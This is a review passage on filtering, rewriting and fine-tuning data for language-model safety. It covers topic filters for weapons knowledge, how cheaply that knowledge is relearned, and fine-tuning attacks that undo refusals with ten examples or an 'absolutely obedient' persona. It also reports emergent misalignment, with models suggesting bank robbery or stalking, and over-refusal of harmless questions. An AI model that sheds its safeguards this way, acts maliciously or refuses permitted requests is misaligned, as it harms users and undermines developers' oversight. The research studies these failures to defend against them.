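In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) went furthest in replacing deletion with other methods. They first had GPT-4o mini use written criteria to score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Mild swearing scores 1, a minor personal insult or sarcastic remark 2, a stereotype or brief mention of self-harm 3, strong profanity or a slur 4, and hate speech or a violent threat 5.

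To score the rest of the data, they combined a language model of 7 billion parameters with a small classifier trained on the sample, and took the higher of the two scores to favour recall. Treatment then depended on the score:

- Pages with a score of 0 stayed as they were.
- For pages scoring 1 to 3, Llama 3.1, in a version with 8 billion parameters, wrote a new version that kept the information and explained why the subject was sensitive.
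- From pages scoring 4 or 5, a model wrote dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why.
- Llama then turned those dialogues into short educational articles about the moral point, which the team calls moral education.

The rewritten pages alone came to about 100 billion tokens. In another version, the team scattered a warning marker through harmful passages. When that model answers a question, the software compares several possible continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

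The team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this data. They fine-tuned each one to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it again on school mathematics problems. Training on these problems tends to weaken a model's refusals, even though the problems are harmless. Finally, the team sent each model harmful requests from standard test sets and counted how often it complied. Before the mathematics training, all the models refused almost every harmful request, so the test measures how well refusals survive later training rather than how rude the model is.

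| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | no figure |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Adding the warning markers and the search that avoids them reduced the figure to about 8 percent. It was about 30 percent when the team used markers only in fine-tuning.

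### Why did the safest data give a less safe model?

Maini and colleagues argue that the rise from 38.8 to 43.8 percent happened because a model that has never read about fraud or bomb threats can't learn how to respond to them. Another possible explanation is that the model had less text to learn from.

The general test scores are evidence against that alternative. They barely changed when the team removed every page with a score above 0, so the model doesn't seem to have become less capable overall. But these tests cover subjects such as school science and common sense, and wouldn't reveal a gap in what a model had read about crime. A direct check would be to delete the same amount of harmless text and repeat the test, as Trhlik and colleagues did for social bias. Without that check, the explanation is plausible but unproven, and a five-point difference between two small models could also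 be partly due to chance.

Prabhumoye and colleagues' results suggest that replacing the deleted text matters. Their models became slightly better at detecting offensive posts when they swapped toxic samples for harmless ones, but detection fell by 8 percent when they removed 2.5 percent of documents without replacing them. The experiments also differed in whether they removed samples or whole documents, so the missing text may not fully explain the difference. Still, the first result fits poorly with the exposure theory, because those models were trained on less toxic text and recognised it no worse. The 32 labelled examples in their prompt may have compensated for the reduced exposure.

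The improvements further down Maini and colleagues' table also have more than one possible cause. The team added each kind of data on top of the last, so the table doesn't show what refusals would achieve without rewritten pages. The refusals closely resemble the behaviour that scores well on the test. A developer could delete every harmful page, have a model write refusals from scratch, and perhaps get much of the same benefit. If so, the result supports adding good examples but has little bearing on whether to keep harmful pages in some form.

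*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, trained four models on 600 billion tokens each. One was trained only on safe pages. The others got the rewritten pages, refusals and markers from the beginning, after 20 percent of training, or after 60 percent. The model trained only on safe pages was the least safe straight after pretraining. This supports adding the new material, but the study had no model trained on unaltered data, so it didn't repeat the comparison that produced the 43.8 percent.

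With ordinary text generation, introducing the safety material after 20 or 60 percent of training gave the safest models. With the search that avoids the warning marker, starting at the beginning was best, probably because the model had longer to connect the marker with harmful text. Starting at the beginning also let classifiers reading the model's internal activations separate safe from harmful pages most cleanly. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that starting earlier also means using more safety material in total. But the amount can't explain everything, since models with more of it weren't consistently safer.

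### Rewriting that tries to change as little as possible

Maini and colleagues turned web pages into lessons, but a developer may want to remove only the abuse. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this aim as finding, for each text *x*, a version *y* that passes some test, such as being free of toxicity, while keeping the distance Δ(*x*, *y*) as small as possible. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, used Gemini models to clean highly toxic conversation logs and to remove personal details from text.

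Rewriting, like filtering, produces false positives. In a test on personal details, Gemini caught 99 percent of them, compared with 53 percent for a commercial detection service, but about a fifth of the numbers Gemini changed were harmless, such as scientific measurements. Smaller models found nearly as many personal details but altered many more harmless numbers.

The method also takes a lot of computing. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training a model of the same size on one. Rewriting a whole dataset with a model as large as the one in training would add about a third to the computing needed for training. Jiang and colleagues give this as the worst case, but the ratio depends on the sizes of the two models. Maini and colleagues used a rewriter with 8 billion parameters for a model with 1.7 billion, so producing each rewritten token took at least one and a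 half times as much computing as training on it. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the same rewriter would add less than 1 percent per token. A developer can also reuse the rewritten text for later models.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, describe a more elaborate method called HSPD. A language model receives a toxic sentence and an instruction to rewrite it without changing the meaning. A second, smaller model, trained on hate speech, processes the same text alongside it. Wherever the hateful model gives a word a much higher probability than the rewriter does, the software lowers that word's chances. It produces several versions and picks the one with the highest value of

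λ(1 − *t*) + (1 − λ)*s*

where *t* is Detoxify's toxicity score, *s* measures how close the version is in meaning to the original, and λ is 0.5 in the main experiment.

The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on the rewritten sentences. For the largest GPT-2, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.54 to 0.18, while the best rival methods lowered it to 0.42. In a separate comparison, rewriting with the instruction alone reduced the chance only to 0.48, so most of the improvement came from suppressing words the hateful model was likely to produce.

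The quality of the output got worse. The share of distinct word pairs, a measure of variety, fell from 0.43 to 0.22, and perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by one to four points, depending on the model. Detoxify was used both to help choose the rewritten sentences and to score the models trained on them, so some of the gain may be specific to Detoxify's scores. The models had also already been pretrained on ordinary web data, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewrote the pretraining data itself.

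### What rewriting distorts

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can lose tone, style, sarcasm and emotional force. That is largely the purpose when a sentence is hateful, but novels, diaries and angry accounts of mistreatment depend on these qualities. The templates Maini and colleagues published are all for producing material suitable for young students, such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a talk between parent and child. A model trained on a hundred billion tokens of this material may learn its patient, explanatory manner as well as its content, and an adult who asks a blunt question may find the answer condescending.

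One of the team's own examples shows how rewriting can remove or distort historical evidence. The original page is an archive caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, which describes the bodies of the three Black victims and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism and "a lack of understanding and respect". The part that the paper prints leaves out the place, the date and the souvenir trade, which is perhaps the most revealing fact on the page. It also introduces an error, because the mob in Duluth used a light pole, not trees.

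Some of this comes from the instructions. The team's early prompts produced versions so sanitised that they left out important details. Later prompts led to versions that kept more, but they also require every sentence to be safe when read out of context. A historian who quotes a racist speech to analyse it can't meet that requirement, because the quotation is harmful without the analysis.

Scoring errors do more damage in a rewriting system than in a filter. When Maini and colleagues were choosing a scoring model, they found that a Llama model gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. Another small model gave a 3 to Christmas worksheets for young children, for "illegal activity". The team rejected these models, but the pair they chose still scored some safe pages too high. A filter that made such a mistake would lose the sunglasses article, whereas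 the rewriting system would turn it into a dialogue in which someone asks about sunglasses and gets a refusal, which teaches the model trained on it to refuse harmless requests. By these criteria, "You fucking did it, congratulations!" could score a 4 for strong profanity and also be turned into a refusal.

Rewriting also introduces the rewriting model's own tendencies into the data, as Trhlik and colleagues suspected when their rewritten text reduced bias less than deletion did. For example, classifiers tend to mistake African American English for abuse, so a rewriting system would receive a disproportionate share of it and probably return much of it in standard English. Deletion would remove the dialect too, but someone auditing the dataset could measure the gap, whereas detecting the loss after rewriting would require comparing the text with the original.

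A faithful rewrite can preserve the contempt in a text as easily as it can preserve a stereotype. For example, "Nobody wants you on a ward, you r-tard" might become "Perhaps ward work isn't the best fit for someone like you," which Detoxify would probably not flag.

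## What happens when a whole sensitive topic is removed?

Developers filter out material such as weapon instructions by topic because rewriting can't make it safe, whereas it can make an insult polite. In experiments with small and medium-sized models, this filtering made the models much worse at the removed topic but hardly changed their scores on general tests. Scores on neighbouring subjects fell more than those on general tests, and anyone able to retrain a model could restore at least some of the missing knowledge.

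### A filter for biological threats

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first checked each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on risky areas of biology. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to delete. Because the classifier ran on so few documents, the whole filter added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

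The strong filter deleted every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main training data. A weaker filter used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained a lot of scientific text, so it deleted 5.0 percent of the documents there instead of 9.4 percent. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

The team tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the software measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, without showing it the options together, and counted the most probable one as its choice.

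| Filter | Threat questions, options shown | Threat questions, options hidden | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25 percent on the threat questions, so the filtered models showed almost no knowledge when the options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The weaker filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it doesn't show that filtering made the model more knowledgeable.

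The team also trained the filtered models on biology papers that Claude had rewritten with wrong facts. This often raised the models' scores on the threat questions. The team suspects that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

### Anthropic's weapons filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider topic that also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. The one that needed the least computation counted names from a list of things that need extra caution. Another used a second model trained on harmful text, and flagged a document if that model predicted it much better than an ordinary model did.

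The most accurate method, with an F1 of 0.96, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet given a set of written rules. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. The team used the smaller model because running Sonnet over the whole training corpus would have cost too much.

They also combined the two in a two-step filter. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, so the filter failed. The F1 scores came from documents that Claude wrote in answer to harmful and harmless exam questions, and real web pages probably look quite different. A classifier's score on generated examples is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will filter a web crawl.

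With the small model alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 percent reduction because they count only the part above the 25 percent that guessing would score:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The drop is 2.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.4 on each score. At the same threshold, the team found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. Stricter filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. The unfiltered model scored not far above guessing, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would lower the score of a model that does well on the subject.

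### Medicine as a stand-in

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine and tried to keep biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They chose medicine as a stand-in for weapons research because models this small learn too little about weapons for researchers to measure how much filtering removes. Medicine overlaps with biology much as weapons research overlaps with ordinary science.

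One study compared deleting whole documents with filtering single tokens. An article in its data is about growing vegetables without soil and mentions salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole article, whereas a token filter can remove just the few words about disease. The token filter's classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to an illness or to a computer program.

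In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to token *i*, training minimises

−Σ *m<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>*

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The other version also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never reads it.

For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did. To measure the effect of scale, Rathi and Radford estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. Matching the largest filtered model would take about one thirtieth of its compute if documents had been filtered, and one seven-thousandth if tokens had been removed.

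That second ratio makes the gap in ability look larger than it is, because prediction improves slowly as computing increases. For example, if a model's loss is proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is the amount of computing, cutting *C* by a factor of 7,000 raises the loss by only 56 percent. Still, the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

The gap widened with size because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same pattern in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, also found it after removing viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences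 instead of text. The trend may not continue indefinitely. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a topic from the few examples a filter misses.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it on the missing topic. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with up to 305 million tokens of threat-related papers. The filtered models resisted relearning the topic for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

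Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a 10,000-step training run costs about $50 in rented computing, provided the attacker already has suitable text. The *Deep Ignorance* team expects that text to be the main obstacle, and notes that the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. This argument is weaker for topics with a large public literature. In the protein experiment, retraining on the removed virus families restored the lost ability and cost at most about $80.

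Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with models of up to a billion parameters, and their filter was far easier to undo. About 100,000 tokens of medical articles were enough for the largest filtered model to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered one. Much of the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* is probably due to the studies' different measures. A model can get better at predicting articles by learning their vocabulary and phrasing, whereas exam questions require facts. Glarou and Jaggi raised the number of tokens needed to undo the filter to about 2 million by adding regular training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text.

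A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions about biological threats, giving models the research abstract that contained each answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied text. The paper suggests that a company running its own model could take advantage of this weakness by withholding a topic from the model and giving trusted users a database about it.

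### Knowledge and dispositions

These successes are hard to reconcile with the experiment by Maini and colleagues, in which a model trained on only the safest pages complied with more harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for removing knowledge but not dispositions, which it calls propensities. Knowledge here means precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A disposition, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on particular facts. Every word in "Nobody wants you on a ward" occurs in harmless novels, so a model could put the sentence together without having read an insult like it. It is much less likely to guess the steps of an unfamiliar laboratory procedure.

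To test the idea, the team attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into harmful behaviour, and it was easier to manipulate with a prompt containing several examples of harmful answers. This fits the hypothesis, but the test covered only one pair of models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have removed a topic and a tone from the same data and attacked the resulting models in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes filtering as apparently more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

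Filtering does change dispositions, so the hypothesis is wrong if taken strictly. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tried halved their model's toxic output. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing text about AI from the training data made a model less likely to misbehave, although adding examples of AI systems behaving well had a much larger effect. The evidence better fits a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which filtering can make a disposition less common but the model can still show it under pressure.

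A model's ability to refuse questions about a topic might also depend on its knowledge of that topic. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered the rest. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

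Rathi and Radford explain the first result by arguing that a model can refuse a whole topic just by noticing unfamiliar words. Their filtered models were much worse at telling texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease, which are both part of the removed topic.

Most real policies require distinctions of that kind, such as answering a question about how a vaccine works but refusing one about making a virus more dangerous. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue that a model makes this distinction better if it knows the dangerous answers. They trained existing models further on hazardous biology, with a marker in front of the most worrying sentences. Then they taught the models to give the hazardous answer when the marker was present and to refuse when it was absent.

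Without the marker, the main 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79 to 18 percent, while its average on biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 80 to 74 percent. Ordinary refusal training cut the WMDP-Bio score to 2 percent but also reduced the other average to 48 percent. When the models had to write their own answers, those using the marker method refused 30 percent of the ordinary virology questions, compared with 48 percent for those given ordinary refusal training. Both rates are high, since the models were supposed to answer these questions.

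Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Deleting a topic may therefore also make a model worse at telling hazardous questions about it from harmless ones. However, their method cannot replace filtering in an open model, because it leaves the knowledge in place and they assume that the attacker has no access to the parameters.

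### What the model also fails to learn

Topic filters remove some documents that have nothing to do with the topic. *Deep Ignorance* includes random samples of the documents its classifier rejected. Among them are a report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about how to stop others from working out how a program was written. The team deliberately set a very low threshold for removal and acknowledges that the filters probably have high false-positive rates.

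Removing a topic harms performance on neighbouring subjects more systematically. Glarou and Jaggi measured their models' loss on the correct answers to exam questions, which is higher when a model assigns those answers a lower probability. The table shows how much higher this loss is for their largest model than for one trained on unfiltered data, so a higher number means a greater decline in ability.

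| What the developers did | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Removed tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Removed documents and added suppression steps | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The token filter removed far more medical ability than the document filter, but on this test it was no more selective. With either filter, the model lost about a third as much ability in biology as in medicine. Suppression during training was more selective, as the loss in biology was only about a seventh of the loss in medicine.

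Rathi and Radford also gave their models health questions that people commonly type into search engines. A Claude model rated the answers from the models trained without medical tokens at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Some were incoherent, but others were mostly coherent and completely false, such as one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. While a made-up answer about weapons might do little harm, one about symptoms could do a lot of harm to the person who has them.

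No published study seems to have measured how a model's answers about sexual health, suicide prevention or atrocities change when a filter removes those topics. General tests would hardly show the loss. MMLU, which most of these studies use to test general knowledge, covers 57 subjects. If a model's accuracy on one of them fell from 60 percent to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and every subject counted equally, the average would drop by only 0.6 points. The medical results are the closest guide, and they suggest that the model would often still answer questions on the removed topic but get them wrong.

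To answer questions about sexual health, a model needs text that covers contraception, infections and consent and includes the blunt words people use when they ask about them. Pornography filters look for many of the same words, so they can remove this text too. Harm-reduction advice for people who use drugs has a similar problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* cites research showing that online platforms tend to remove such advice while leaving up advertisements for drugs.

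A model that talks to people at risk of suicide needs advice like that in the nurses' thread and examples of how people hint at suicidal thoughts. A model trained on no text about suicide might interpret "I won't be a burden much longer" as good news.

Answering questions about atrocities requires survivors' testimony, the perpetrators' own words, and deniers' claims along with the evidence against them. Much of this material reads as hateful or violent out of context. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful pages instead of deleting them, partly to preserve historical facts, but their rewrite of the Duluth lynching caption dropped some of those facts.

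A government may also want such facts to disappear. In *Position*, a 2026 paper on how the powerful could misuse methods for making AI safe, Ball and Hackemann point out that a keyword filter can remove a historical event as easily as a recipe for a bomb. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin by filtering "problematic" information out of their training data. Chinese chatbots also refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, but developers train them to refuse, so the refusals don't show what the filtering did. More telling evidence is that some Western models censor their answers when users write in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to state influence over the text available in that language. If they are right, removing a topic from the web in one language can affect models whose developers never chose to filter it.

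Roland and colleagues propose a way to remove a topic for some users and keep it for others. Their model has a large shared core and a small extra module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Training puts most of what the model learns from virology papers into the virology module, and switching that module off leaves a model that performs much like one trained without the papers. In their main test, one training run replaced the five that separate filtered models would have needed. The method also removed a subject more thoroughly than filtering did when only some of the relevant documents were labeled. It suits virology, where a company can check who works in a laboratory. It is less useful for sexual health or suicide, because the people who need those answers are members of the public, and many would rather not identify themselves.

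## Does filtering matter more for fine-tuning data?

Each example has far more influence in fine-tuning than in pretraining, so a bad one that a filter misses can do more damage. But much of the data that does damage in experiments contains no abuse, swearing or forbidden topics, so a filter for harmful language would not catch it.

### Why a few examples carry so much weight

A fine-tuning example usually pairs a prompt *x* with an answer *y*, and training minimises

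−log *p*(*y* | *x*)

In fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the answers, not the prompts. An answer such as "You fucking did it, congratulations!" therefore shows the model how to address its users. In pretraining, the same sentence is one of billions and helps the model predict how friends talk. A profanity filter that does more harm than good in pretraining may therefore make sense for fine-tuning answers.

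Fine-tuning sets are also small. Many of the experiments below use about 6,000 examples, so 60 bad ones make up 1 percent, compared with 97 million pages for Ettinger and colleagues' 9.7 billion web documents. Because fine-tuning comes last, no later text dilutes what the model learns from it.

Careful pretraining doesn't reliably protect a model during fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* fine-tuned four models on narrowly harmful advice, such as bad medical tips. All four then misbehaved on unrelated questions, whether or not their pretraining data had been filtered. Maini and colleagues' models kept more of their refusals through later training, but that training used harmless mathematics problems.

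### Ten examples in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small amount of data could undo the safety training of that year's models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then sent each one 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst score, before and after fine-tuning.

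| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 10 harmless examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
| Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

Training on the ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. For Llama 2, the attack took five parameter updates. The obedience figures are the highest from several training lengths, and the test requests addressed the model by its new obedient name, so the figures show what an attacker could achieve rather than what an ordinary user would encounter.

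The Alpaca and Dolly datasets were meant only to make a model helpful. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models either lost part of their safety training or learned to put helpfulness ahead of safety.

Existing filters missed most of the answers in a set of 100 openly harmful examples. Perspective flagged 17 percent, OpenAI's moderation service 21 percent and Detoxify 27 percent. GPT-4 with a written policy flagged all 100 examples, but none of the four tools flagged any of the ten obedience examples. Adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to the fine-tuning data cut the rate of harmful answers after the 100-example attack from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, still far above the 1.8 percent before fine-tuning.

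These models are long out of date, and Qi and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI before publishing. In more recent experiments, harmless-looking data can still weaken a model's safety.

### From insecure code to robbing a bank

Qi and colleagues measured whether a model would go along with a harmful request, but fine-tuning can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same kind of insecure code when the prompt asked for it for teaching purposes. A filter that examined only the answers could not have distinguished the harmful set from the teaching set. *Persona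 Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends these findings.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurdly wrong advice, and is also harder to spot.

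To find out why, they broke the model's internal activity into about two million recurring features and looked for those that grew stronger after the bad training. The most influential one responds to toxic speech, especially quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Artificially strengthening the toxic-speech feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it in the retrained models reduced their misbehaviour.

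Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or mocking character, so fine-tuning on it reduces the training error fastest by making that character more active. The model then shows the character's other habits too. Polite text can therefore strengthen a feature associated with abusive text, and screening by tone can miss it.

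Studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found it in every model tested, including some with only a few billion parameters. The training data probably explains much of the difference, since Paulo and colleagues used bad advice, which had more effect than insecure code in Wang and colleagues' tests too.

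### What swearing changes besides vocabulary

An online post, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, describes a test more relevant to profanity filters. One model wrote answers about random Wikipedia topics, and another rewrote them with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models screened the results and rejected any that were hostile to the reader or insulted a group. The experimenter then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the roughly 2,000 answers that remained.

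The model swore when asked Betley and colleagues' questions, as expected, but its manner also changed. When told that a user was bored, it demanded details and added, "Don't be a fucking pussy about it." It expressed more radical political opinions and selfish wishes, and was less coherent. In one answer, it asked for help tracking down a woman who had cut off contact. The model had apparently learned more than swearing from the training answers, even though they had passed a check meant to exclude hostility towards the reader.

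A judge model rated many of these answers as badly misaligned, even though it was told to ignore swearing. The experimenter read the 75 worst-rated answers and found 10 clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. The other 63 mostly read like someone who swears a lot. The comparison model produced no malicious answers.

This fits Wang and colleagues' account of characters, but the model trained on profanity took on a different character. It became rude and occasionally nasty, whereas models trained on insecure code or bad advice can sound like film villains. The evidence is thin because the study used one small model, relied mainly on one reader of the answers, and gave no total from which to calculate a rate. Profane answers also differ more from a model's normal output than polite ones do, so training on them may have changed the model more. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recommends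 measuring coherence and ability alongside misbehaviour for a similar reason, since a damaged model can look malicious.

Changing a model's style can have simpler side effects. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that a model trained to write in a different style gave far fewer of the risk warnings that Korean rules require in investment advice. Most of this drop also occurred when the original model was limited to equally short answers. The new style's shorter answers left less room for warnings, and a filter for bad content would not have flagged that risk.

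### How much bad data is too much?

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000. Broad misbehaviour appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only at 75 percent for insecure code. The toxic feature was already more active with 5 percent bad examples, although no test of the model's answers showed a problem at that level.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was 10 to 90 percent wrong. Their graphs show a noticeable moral decline only when more than 75 percent of the data was wrong, and none at all for code. But they describe the effect of 10 to 25 percent bad data as insignificant in one place and dramatic in another, so the paper is a poor basis for setting a threshold.

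Such thresholds may also be too generous. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained on sets of recipes in which 10, 20 or 30 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The models seemed well behaved on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to the poisonous recipes, and did so more often as the share of poisonous recipes rose. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have concluded that 10 percent was safe.

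The number of bad examples matters as well as their share. Paulo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5 percent of the set (295 examples) had a slightly larger effect than training on the full set. Training on 1 percent (59 examples) had little effect unless the examples were repeated.

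The bad examples weren't equally harmful either. Removing the 20 percent that Paulo and colleagues estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40 percent, while removing the least influential raised it to almost 55 percent. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful content, was much less useful for choosing which bad examples to remove. But when half the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, and filtering with it worked about as well as using the influence estimates. A content filter is still worth using on a mixed set whose bad answers are recognisable.

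### Tracing the damage to particular examples

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, an October paper, ignore what a text says and estimate what training on it would do. The gradient *g*(*z*) of an example *z* shows how the training error on *z* changes as each parameter changes. A small training step of size η moves the parameters by −η*g*(*z*). The error on some unsafe answer *t* then changes by approximately

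−η *g*(*z*) · *g*(*t*)

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, training on *z* makes the unsafe answer more likely, even if *z* is an arithmetic problem about cherry trees.

A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Reddy and colleagues compressed it to 64 numbers per layer and used only the last four blocks of a small Qwen model. This let them process all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning set, in about an hour on eight processors. They compared each example with 43,469 unsafe answers and removed the 20 percent of examples that matched most closely.

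For comparison, they had an 8-billion-parameter model score every example from 0 to 5, using Maini and colleagues' written criteria, and removed the worst 20 percent. They then fine-tuned several models on each version and attacked them with automatically generated strings of characters. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Data removed | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 1B | Olmo 1B | Llama 8B |
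|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| Worst 20% by 0–5 score | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Top 20% by gradient | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

The gradient filter performed best every time, with little loss on tests of general ability. It also did best against an attack that leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns, though by smaller margins.

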